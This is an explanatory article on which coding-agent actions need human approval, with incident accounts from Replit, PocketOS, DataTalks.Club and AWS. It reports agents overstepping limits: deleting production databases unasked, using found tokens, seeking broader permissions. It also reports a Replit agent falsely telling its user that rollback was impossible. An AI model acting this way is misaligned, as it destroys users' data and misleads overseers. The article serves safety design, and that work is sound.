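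Suppose a developer has spent the morning rewriting a tax calculation in three files and hasn't committed any of it. She asks an agent to fix an unrelated bug. The agent's fix goes wrong, and it runs `git reset --hard` to clear the mess. The reset removes both the agent's edits and her morning's work, which she hadn't asked the agent to discard, and there is no commit to restore it from. The action involves only three files and doesn't touch production, so a policy that checked only the number of objects and the environment would allow it.

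The command is the same in both cases, but the output of `git status`, which lists uncommitted edits, is different. According to Anthropic, the reviewer model in Claude Code now receives this output before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

A policy can also require the agent to save the edits in a commit on a spare branch before it resets anything. The developer could then recover her work, and the reset wouldn't need approval. A later command could still delete the whole project from her computer, including the spare branch, so it's safer to send a copy to the server as well.

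The exception for a clean tree should cover only the plain form of the command. If the agent adds the name of an older commit, the reset moves the branch back to that commit and removes the later ones from the branch. Git normally keeps those later commits on the computer for some weeks, but finding them takes some skill.

### A database delete with and without a backup

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test orders from its live database, and the agent writes a command that deletes every order dated before 2020. Before running it, the agent can count the matching rows without changing any data. The company expects about 400, so a count of 80,000 is enough to show that something is wrong. The likely reason is that an old import stored missing dates as 1 January 1970, which makes thousands of recent orders look old.

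Suppose instead that nobody counts, and the agent deletes all 80,000 rows at 15:00. The company has a backup from 02:00 in a separate account, and last month staff practised restoring a backup, which took forty minutes. They can load the backup next to the live database and copy back the missing rows, which keeps the orders customers have placed since 02:00. Restoring the entire backup over the live database would erase those thirteen hours of orders. Even the careful method loses any changes staff made to the deleted rows after the backup, and customers can't see their orders for at least forty minutes. The delete should therefore wait for approval even with this backup.

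If the company has no backup, the deletion is irreversible, and an approval prompt is weak protection because the reviewer sees a plausible date condition and probably approves. A better policy would forbid the deletion until someone has copied the rows elsewhere.

An untested backup should count as no backup. The file may be empty, or nobody may have the key to decrypt it, and companies tend to discover these problems only when they need to restore the data.

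### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent more than a week building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's production database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Fortune (2025) reported similar numbers and quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

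The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text given to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it on Replit.

The production test might not have caught this. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reported. SaaStr hadn't realised this, so someone there could have sincerely said that the agent wasn't working on production. The third test doesn't depend on how Replit arranged its databases. Lemkin hadn't asked the agent to delete anything, and he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. A program that held unrequested deletions for approval would have stopped the command.

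Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit couldn't roll back a database. In a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. A usable copy had existed all along, but Lemkin nearly gave up on it because he relied on the agent's answer. Whoever applies the copy test should check the hosting company's documentation or, better, do a practice restore.

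Replit has since separated the development and production databases. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so they don't directly change live data. Replit says that rolling an app back to an earlier checkpoint now restores only the development database, so someone who loses production data has to use the separate recovery history or a daily backup.

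### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the cloud equivalent of a disk, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes.

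Abdelwahab confirms the main facts on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and writes that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's API deleted the volume as soon as it received the agent's request. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the third test would have caught this too. The production test would have worked only if somebody had looked up what the volume contained. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it produced a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own action is not reliable evidence of the cause, but such a guess would fit the events. The agent deleted a single volume, so counting objects would have helped only if the policy counted what was inside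 it.

The copy test would also have caught this deletion. Crane says that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quotes its documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab gives a slightly different account, in which the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use them and fell back on a three-month-old copy. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes spending the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

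The outage lasted more than thirty hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Railway then recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the recovery took about thirty minutes once they were in touch, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

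Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, so a copy may well have survived where the token couldn't reach it. But PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help and, for more than a day, didn't know whether it could be restored. For a business, the copy test should therefore also check whether its own staff can start the restore, or at least whether the provider has promised to do it within a certain time.

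Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Leib quotes his suggestions, which include typing the volume's name and approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, because an agent that can find the volume can usually find its name. A message to someone's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read it.

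### Soft deletion, retention periods and versioning

A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as those made in the dashboard. With this approach, called *soft deletion*, the system marks an object as deleted and hides it, but keeps the data until a deadline passes. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

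With this change, a volume deleted through the same API call can be restored for two days. A company could now reasonably let an agent delete volumes in its own test environment without asking. Deleting production volumes should still require approval, because customers can't use the database until it is restored. If an agent made the same mistake today, PocketOS could undo it from the dashboard. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, well within the two-day limit.

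Other mistakes take longer to notice. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 17:00 on Sunday, sixteen hours before staff return at 9:00 on Monday. A company that doesn't check its systems at weekends needs a window of at least three days, and longer over holidays.

A *retention period* is how long a system keeps old data. By default, Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database for seven days, and the owner can restore the database to any second in that period. Owners can shorten the period to as little as six hours or turn the history off, and some plans offer 28 days. A longer period costs more because it uses more storage. Replit can also keep one full backup a day, which costs less but gives fewer restore points. With daily backups alone, a mistake just before the next backup could mean losing almost a full day of data.

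*Versioning* similarly protects against overwriting by keeping the earlier version each time someone saves a new one. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without consulting the reviewer model, and Anthropic's reason is that people can review those edits through version control. But version control protects only committed work, so an agent that overwrites the developer's unfinished tax calculation does the same damage as one that resets it.

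These protections create destructive actions that a policy can easily overlook. Emptying a recycle bin, deleting old versions or shortening a retention period may change nothing visible to users, but each can remove the copy that made earlier deletions safe. If the agent can take these actions with the same credentials, the copy fails the first test. The policy should forbid agents from taking them, or at least require approval every time.

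Soft deletion is also unsuitable when data must be permanently erased. If a customer exercises a legal right to have their personal data erased, hiding the record for 48 hours isn't enough, and neither is deleting it while a copy remains in 28 days of history. An agent can find the records and prepare the final deletion, but a person should check the list before it runs because the deletion is meant to be irreversible.

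## Which identity and access changes should wait for approval?

An *identity* is an account that a person or program uses to sign in to a system. Its *permissions* determine what it can do there, and a *role* is a named set of permissions that an administrator can give to many identities. Identity and access changes alter who can sign in, what proof they need, what they can do, or whether the system records their activity.

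Removing someone's access doesn't undo what they did with it. Suppose an agent mistakenly gives a contractor an administrator role on a payroll system at 10:00, and a manager removes it at 10:05. The list of roles is now the same as before, but in those five minutes the contractor could have downloaded everyone's salary, changed the bank details on a payment or created a second account that still works.

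A new role is harder to review than a command that drops a table, where the approver can see what will be destroyed. The role does no harm by itself, so the approver has to work out what its holder could do with it. A new role can also weaken other parts of the approval policy. For example, a backup in a separate account is out of an agent's reach only until somebody gives the agent access to that account.

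This helps explain why Waghmare and Sufi list access and credential changes under R3, where they suggest that the agent ask for approval every time. But a large company that did this for every access change would need a person to approve hundreds of harmless grants, so it's worth distinguishing between kinds of access change.

### How AWS labels access changes

Cloud providers already label many of these operations. AWS sorts the operations of each of its services into five access levels, according to AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries*:

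| Access level | What the operation can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Show that something exists, without its contents | Listing the files in a storage bucket |
| Read | Show contents and attributes, without editing them | Fetching a stored file |
| Tagging | Change only the tags attached to something | Tagging a role |
| Write | Create, delete or modify things | Deleting a storage bucket |
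| Permissions management | Control who has access | Changing a storage bucket's access rules |

AWS's current definition of permissions management covers "actions that control access within AWS services". It excludes network controls such as security groups, which work like firewalls. AWS uses the same wording for its separate European cloud. It advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor who holds these permissions, so requiring approval for all permissions management actions is a sensible first rule.

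The rule misses a lot, though. AWS describes most operations in IAM, its service for managing accounts and permissions, as permissions management, but its list of IAM actions gives only 23 that label and labels more than twice as many as write. Attaching a set of permissions to a user counts as permissions management, but adding the user to a group counts as a write, even if it's the administrators' group. Creating an access key, setting a user's first password, switching off a sign-in device and deleting a user are also writes. Deleting an account's password rules counts as permissions management, but updating them doesn't, although an update could weaken them almost as much.

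AWS designed these levels to summarise what somebody's permissions allow, so they make an incomplete approval policy. An organisation should start with the permissions management label and add the relevant write operations by hand. Most of IAM's list and read operations can run without approval, and an agent can use them to gather evidence for the approver.

### Permissions requested and permissions granted

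Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the entire account. The reviewer model in Claude Code caught the mismatch before the grant went through.

| | Requested | What the role would have granted |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Reading | All operations, including deleting things and giving access to others |
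| Objects | Billing information | Everything in the account |

The administrator role would have let its holder open the bills, so it would have passed a test of whether the task succeeded. Benchmarks often have the same limitation. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, reports that existing benchmarks checked whether an agent could get past a permission request, but not whether it should have granted the permission.

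The comparison can be made into a rule:

excess = permissions granted − permissions requested

If a role includes any excess permissions, the agent should look for a narrower one instead of granting it. If none exists, the approval prompt should list the excess permissions so that a person can decide whether to accept them or create a new role.

An access change may need approval even if it grants no more than the user requested. If a user asks for full administrative control and the agent grants exactly that, the grant is still high-risk. A rule against excess permissions wouldn't flag it, because the rule checks only whether the change matches the request.

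The comparison should also cover the recipient and the duration. Suppose a manager writes, "Give Priya read access to the March invoices until Friday", and the agent gives the whole finance group permanent read access to all invoices. The manager did ask for read access, but the agent gave it to too many people, for too many invoices and for too long.

A role's name is poor evidence of what it grants, because someone may have added permissions to "billing-viewer" since naming it. AWS has read-only operations that simulate whether a set of permissions would allow a particular action. Before approving the billing role, the approver could use these to check whether it allows deleting a server. The simulation covers only the actions somebody thinks to test, so the approver should also see the full list of permissions. If the agent is editing a set of permissions that several people share, the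 approver also needs to know who else has it, and AWS can list them.

It can be harder to establish what the user requested. The rule is based on *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another, so no fixed list of permissions will suit every task. Software can try to derive the list from the user's words, but those may be ambiguous, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), and a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. "Help Priya with the invoices" could mean reading them or editing them, so the agent should assume the narrower meaning or ask the user.

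Agents sometimes choose more authority than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Six of the models used a broader tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, but 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

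Temporary errors, such as a lost connection, made this more common. GPT-5.2 often switched to a broader tool when narrow ones failed this way. It did so immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Some of these switches seem reasonable, since an engineer might also try something else after two failures. But a lost connection doesn't mean the agent needs more authority, and an approval policy can require it to ask before switching. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

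### Creating, rotating and deleting credentials

A new credential is another way into an account, and it keeps working even if someone later cancels the old one. The approver needs to know which account it opens, what that account can do and when the credential expires. They also need to know where the agent will store it, because anyone who can read that location can use the credential. By default, Anthropic's reviewer model blocks Claude Code from printing a live credential into the conversation or a file, and from writing to a secret manager, a program that stores passwords and keys.

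*Rotating* a credential means replacing it, either on a schedule or because it may have leaked. The usual danger is that a program still depends on the old one. Suppose an agent replaces the key for a payment service and updates the website but not the job that sends refunds every night. Customers can still pay, so nobody notices the problem until customers complain about missing refunds. The approver therefore needs a list of the programs that use the key. AWS can report when a key was last used, but a key that has been idle for 29 days may still be needed by a monthly payroll job.

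AWS lets an administrator deactivate a key instead of deleting it. If something breaks, the administrator can reactivate the key, but nobody can restore a deleted one. A policy could let an agent deactivate keys in a test account without asking, but require approval to delete any key. In live systems, both actions should wait for approval, because even a short interruption affects customers.

A stolen key is an exception, since waiting for approval gives the thief more time to use it. The organisation can decide in advance that an agent may deactivate a key as soon as a named member of staff reports it stolen. If only the agent suspects that a key is stolen, deactivating it should still require approval.

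### Sign-in requirements, deleted accounts and lockout

Many systems require proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. If an agent switches this off for the whole company, anyone who has an employee's password can log in to that employee's account. Switching it back on doesn't undo anything an intruder did in the meantime. The approver should see the old and new settings, the number of accounts affected, the reason for the change and when the old setting will return.

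Deleting an account may also delete its keys, group memberships and files, and creating a new account with the same name doesn't restore them. The approver needs a list of what the account owns and confirmation that its user has left, preferably from HR. A long period without sign-ins is weaker evidence, because the person may be on leave. On AWS, an administrator can first remove the user's password and deactivate their keys, which blocks sign-ins with those credentials but keeps the account.

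Changes like these can also cause *lockout*, where people lose access they need. It often results from an attempt to improve security. Suppose an agent requires physical security keys before 30 of the 80 employees have received theirs. Those 30 can't work until someone reverses the change. In a hospital, even twenty minutes without access to medication records could seriously harm a patient.

Lockout is worst when it affects the people who could reverse it. Suppose a company with three administrator accounts asks an agent to remove every administrator who hasn't signed in for 90 days. The owner uses her account weekly, a colleague is on parental leave, and the third account is deliberately kept unused for emergencies. The agent removes the last two, as instructed. A month later the owner loses the phone she signs in with, and nobody in the company can restore her access.

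Comparing the requested and actual changes wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent did exactly what the company asked. Lockout needs a separate test, which a change passes only if at least two people could still sign in by independent means afterward and reverse it. Two people who depend on the same phone system don't meet this requirement, because one fault could lock out both. Before the change runs, the people concerned should confirm that they can sign in. The agent's ability to reverse the change shouldn't count, since the change may remove the agent's access too.

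If the change fails this test, the policy should forbid it until someone sets up another way in, because approval doesn't make the change safer.

### Turning off logging and changing the agent's own permissions

An *audit log* records who did what in a system. If an agent turns it off for an hour, nobody can recover that hour's record. The log may also be the only way to investigate another mistake. In the payroll example, the manager would check it to see what the contractor opened between 10:00 and 10:05.

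An agent may have an innocent reason to turn off a log, such as a full disk. The approver should ask which events the system would stop recording, for how long, and whether something else would solve the problem. For example, moving old logs to another disk would free space without interrupting logging. Debugging messages are less important, and an agent can reasonably turn them off in a test environment without approval. No agent should be able to turn off the record of its own actions.

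Anthropic puts disabling logging in the same category as changing the agent's own permission settings, because both make a system harder to monitor or defend. OpenAI lists weakening security settings among the actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm.

An agent that can change its own permissions can change the policy that governs all its later actions. Suppose an agent requests a rule allowing every database command because approval prompts are slowing down a migration. The developer wants the migration to finish and may approve the rule without considering that it will also apply to later tasks. The policy should therefore forbid agents from changing their own permissions and leave any necessary changes to an administrator. Anthropic takes a related precaution: its reviewer model can't read allow rules from a project's own settings files, because anyone who can edit the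 project could add them.

The same restriction should apply to starting another agent with fewer checks, because the effect is much the same. Claude Code's reviewer model blocks this by default when the second agent would run without human approval or a sandbox.

### Credentials that an agent finds during a task

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anyone who holds the token can act as the engineer on GitHub, a service that stores code. Anthropic attributes the upload to an overeager model that took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

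Not everyone with access to the company's cluster should be able to act as the engineer. Someone may already have taken the token before the uploaded copy is deleted, so it's safer to cancel the token and issue a new one. Before approving an upload like this, a person needs to know whose token it is, what it gives access to and who can read files at the destination.

In another case from the log, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched systematically through settings and configuration files for other tokens. Being allowed to read a file doesn't authorise an agent to use the credentials in it. Anthropic's reviewer model is meant to block this behaviour because someone may have issued those tokens for a different task. In the PocketOS deletion, an agent did serious damage with a token that somebody had created for managing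 web domains.

The agent also can't be sure what the error means. The original token may have expired, in which case someone should renew it. Or an administrator may have refused access on purpose, and using another token would override that decision. In both cases the agent should report the error and wait.

Some credentials in files are there for the agent to use. Anthropic lets Claude Code read a project's `.env` file, where developers usually keep passwords and keys, and send each credential to the service it belongs to. The computer that the agent runs on has its own identity, which may have access to systems unrelated to the project, so Anthropic's reviewer model blocks the agent from using it until the organisation's settings name the identity that the task should use. OpenAI's reviewer model also blocks probing for credentials, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

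A workable rule is that an agent may use a credential without asking if the user or the project's settings provide it for that service and task. Otherwise, the agent should ask the credential's owner, who may not be the user. The request should state the credential's purpose, what it gives access to, and the error that prompted the request.

### Do routine, time-limited grants need a person?

One objection to requiring approval is that a large company may handle hundreds of access requests a week, most of them routine. If a person has to review each one, they soon start approving out of habit. Staff may also ask for broad, permanent access so that they don't have to ask again. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a cloud vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. A narrow grant that expires in an hour would leave far less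 unused access, even if no person approved it.

Agents also make narrow grants more practical. Companies usually assign permissions by job because resetting an employee's permissions for every task would take too long. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues. The agent then never receives credentials it doesn't need and can't misuse them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) goes further and recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. AWS already supports requests for temporary access, and its customers can write rules based on the duration requested.

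Access can also end when the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. In one example, an agent has to change how two files handle a time limit. It starts with access to the first file, receives access to the second on request, and loses that access once the tests pass.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to use a grant after it should have ended, and the other version permitted all 10, as expected from the design. More usefully, PORTICO completed the tasks just as well as the other version, even though it revoked access. The tests were small, however, and relied on someone having correctly written down what each task needed.

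The objection seems right for many grants, but an expiry time doesn't make every grant safe. It keeps forgotten access from lasting for years, but an agent can copy a customer database in much less than an hour. So whether a grant needs approval should depend mainly on what the recipient could do before it expires.

A grant can go ahead without a person's approval if the organisation has already approved that role for that group of recipients, the grant gives no excess access, and the system ends it automatically. The role also must not let its holder view confidential data, change production systems or change anyone's access.

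| Grant | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An on-call engineer reads a test server's error logs for two hours | Allow | The logs contain only invented data, and the access ends by itself. |
| A developer edits a test database until 18:00 | Allow | A script rebuilds the database every night. |
| An analyst reads customers' medical records for ten minutes | Ask | Ten minutes is long enough to copy them. |
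| An engineer administers the live database for an hour | Ask | One command could delete it. |
| A salesperson reads a public price list with no end date | Ask | The access is harmless, but nothing will remove it if the person changes jobs. |

The last row may be too strict, and a company could reasonably allow permanent access to anything it already publishes. It might require two people to approve the administrator role on the live database.

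Extending a role should count as a new grant, because an agent that renews a one-hour role every hour has permanent access. The company might allow one automatic renewal and then require a person to decide whether the job still needs the role. It should also track how often its rules block access that people turn out to need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If the same harmless request repeatedly needs approval, the company can add that role to its pre-approved list.

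## Which infrastructure changes should wait for approval?

*Infrastructure* means the servers, networks, databases and other systems that software runs on. People used to set these up by hand, typing commands or clicking through a cloud provider's website. Many organisations now use *infrastructure as code*, which means they describe the infrastructure in text files, and a tool creates, changes or destroys the real systems to match the files.

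Infrastructure as code suits coding agents, which are good at editing text files. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Changing one word can destroy a database, while adding a hundred lines may only create an unused test server. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool from HashiCorp, can show the effect in advance.

### Terraform's plan and apply steps

Terraform's `plan` command proposes changes to infrastructure, and its `apply` command makes them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `plan` reads the current settings of the real systems, compares them with the configuration files and lists the changes that would make the systems match the files.

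To do this, Terraform needs a *state file*, its record of the real systems it manages. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record that the database in the text files is already running, so it plans to create another. If the state file lists a database that is no longer in the text files, Terraform plans to destroy that database.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* lists five operations that an apply can carry out. An approver should check different things for each:

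| Operation | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Adding a second web server | The cost, who can reach it, and whether the number of new objects makes sense |
| Update in place | Giving a database more memory | Whether the change causes a restart |
| Replace (destroy and re-create) | Rebuilding a server because one of its settings can't change while it exists | What the old object stores, and who loses service in the meantime |
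| Destroy | Removing an old network | Whether anything still uses it |
| Invoke an action | Running a cloud function after an update | What the function does |

It is better to approve the Terraform plan than the command or the edit to the text files. The command, `terraform apply`, looks the same whether it renames a label or deletes everything. The edit may not mention every object that will be replaced, because one Terraform setting replaces an object whenever a different object changes.

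People may also examine plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of requests to run a single action. These figures are only suggestive, since the plans are descriptions of intended work, not Terraform plans, and users may reject many of them because they prefer another approach.

An agent can run Terraform's plan step without approval, since it changes nothing. But a saved plan file stores any passwords in plain text, even if Terraform hides them on screen, so the agent shouldn't post the file where outsiders can open it.

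### When a one-word edit replaces a database

Suppose an auditor tells a company to encrypt the disk that holds its customer database. An agent changes `encrypted = false` to `encrypted = true` in the Terraform files. A reviewer would see a one-word change that improves security.

Suppose also that the cloud provider can encrypt a disk only when it creates the database. Terraform can't update the setting in place, so by default it would destroy the existing database and create an encrypted but empty one. The plan ends with a count of one object to add, none to change and one to destroy.

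Terraform's `create_before_destroy` option reverses the order. This is useful for a web server, because the new server can take over before the old one disappears. The option doesn't copy data, though, so the company would still lose its customer records.

A safer method is to create an encrypted copy next to the old database, check it, move customers to it and keep the old database for a few weeks. Destroying the old database then becomes a separate change with its own approval.

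Terraform can produce machine-readable plans, so a policy can sort them automatically. A plan could run without approval if it affects only the agent's own test environment, makes only the changes the user asked for and invokes no actions. A plan should wait for approval if it affects production or if it replaces or destroys something that stores data. If that data has no tested copy elsewhere, the policy should forbid the plan until someone makes one.

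The approval prompt should list replaced and destroyed objects first. If a plan changes sixty labels and replaces one database, the approver could easily miss the database in the middle of the list.

### The approved plan must be the one that runs

Suppose that at 10:00 a manager approves a plan to add two servers. At 11:00 a colleague removes a database from the text files, believing another team now manages it. At 14:00 the agent runs `terraform apply`.

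Unless the agent supplies a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one at 14:00, and that plan would also destroy the database. Terraform normally prompts for confirmation before applying a new plan, but HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes an option, `-auto-approve`, that skips this prompt even for deletions. An agent that used this option would delete the database, although the manager had approved only two new servers.

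The agent can avoid this by saving the plan to a file before the manager reviews it. When the agent later passes that file to `apply`, Terraform carries out the saved plan instead of making a new one. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation, because it treats passing the file as approval. That makes sense when a person runs the command after reading the plan, but an agent can save a plan and apply it within seconds, without anyone seeing it.

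The approval policy therefore has to require a check that the plan being run is the one that was approved. When a person approves a plan, a program outside the agent's control can record the plan file's *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The program then runs only a plan file with the same checksum and blocks any `apply` command without a saved plan.

A saved plan can still go out of date if someone changes a server by hand after the approval, so approvals should expire, perhaps after an hour. The policy should also reject plans made with `-refresh=false`, which stops Terraform from checking the real systems first. HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

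### What `prevent_destroy` and deletion protection cover

Terraform users can add a `prevent_destroy` rule to an object in their text files. Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy that object, including a plan to replace it. In the encryption example, the agent would have received an error.

The rule stops working if someone removes the object's whole entry from the configuration files. According to HashiCorp, Terraform doesn't store the rule in the state file, so the rule disappears with the entry and Terraform destroys the object. An agent tidying up the configuration files could cause this by accident. To stop managing a database without destroying it, the agent has to use a separate setting that removes the database only from Terraform's records.

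Cloud providers offer their own *deletion protection*, which blocks a request to delete a database regardless of the tool that sends it. The two protections cover different mistakes:

| What happens | `prevent_destroy` | Provider's deletion protection |
|---|---|---|
| A Terraform plan would replace the database | Blocks the plan | Blocks the deletion |
| An agent removes the database's entry and applies the files | No protection | Blocks the deletion |
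| An agent deletes the database with the provider's command-line tool | No protection | Blocks the deletion |
| An agent deletes every row inside the database | No protection | No protection |
| An agent switches the protection off and then deletes the database | No protection | No protection |

Switching off deletion protection, as in the last row, looks harmless in a plan because it appears as an in-place update to a single setting. The deletion it allows may come in a later plan. A policy should forbid agents from switching off either protection in production, or at least require approval, with the request explaining what the change would make possible.

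HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, because it makes some changes impossible and stops Terraform from removing an environment in one step. These limits would be a nuisance in a test environment that a team rebuilds every day, but they seem worth accepting to protect a production database.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

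Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He was also using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again.

Grigorev stopped the `terraform apply` partway and told the agent to delete the duplicates. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates individually. He didn't stop it, because he thought only the duplicates would be deleted.

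The command destroyed the production database, the network and the servers. AWS's automated backups disappeared along with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that he had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He mentioned neither the mode nor the instructions in his original post.

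Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reported that the command wiped the setups of both websites. Grigorev, who is the better source, describes losing only the course platform. Nolan (2026) also spoke to him for *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, but Anthropic hadn't replied to her request for comment when the article appeared, so the public accounts depend mainly on Grigorev's word. He blames himself more than the agent, so he is less likely to be shifting responsibility.

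This case shows why someone should approve the plan and not the command. A plan made after the swap would have listed the production database, whereas `terraform destroy` was a plausible way to carry out a sensible request, "Destroy the duplicates." The first plan had also been a warning, because Grigorev told Rootly that it would have created about a hundred objects when he expected five or six. By the time he questioned this, the agent was already applying the plan.

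The swapped state file would have been harder for a policy to catch, because unpacking an archive looks like ordinary file work. But replacing a state file changes which real systems every later Terraform command affects, so it should wait for approval like any other infrastructure change. Grigorev has since moved the file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.

He has also switched on `prevent_destroy` and AWS's deletion protection. Every night, a program tests his backups by building a new database from the latest one and running a simple query on it. After the incident, he decided to review every plan and run the Terraform commands himself.

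### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires it.

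Amazon confirms the interruption but disputes the explanation. It blames user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

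They also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon made the narrower claim that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. Amazon confirmed the interruption and the misconfigured role, but the claims about the deletion and the 13 hours come from anonymous sources.

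Both explanations could be true. A role with too many permissions would explain how an agent was able to delete a production environment, but not why it chose to. In Terraform, deleting and recreating a resource is called a replacement. This is often a good way to repair a test server, but in production, customers lose the service until the new environment works.

Someone other than the person running the agent should approve changes to production infrastructure. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but the person who answers may be the engineer who wants the job finished. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

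### Commands that don't come with a plan

Agents also change infrastructure with direct commands, which don't automatically produce a plan. Claude presumably used such commands when it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods at Anthropic, before Claude Code's reviewer model flagged them.

The harm from stopping pods depends on what they run as well as how many are stopped. If a pod runs a copy of a web server, the cluster may replace it within seconds without anyone noticing. But a training job loses all progress since its last save. If a job uses 400 GPUs and last saved two hours ago, stopping it wastes 800 GPU-hours.

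For commands like these, a policy can require the agent to write its own plan before it stops anything. The plan would list the affected pods, what each one runs, who started it and when it last saved its work. The person could then approve stopping only the 1,900 idle pods, for example. The agent should submit the exact list for approval, because a pattern such as "every pod whose name begins with test" might match different pods by the time the command runs.

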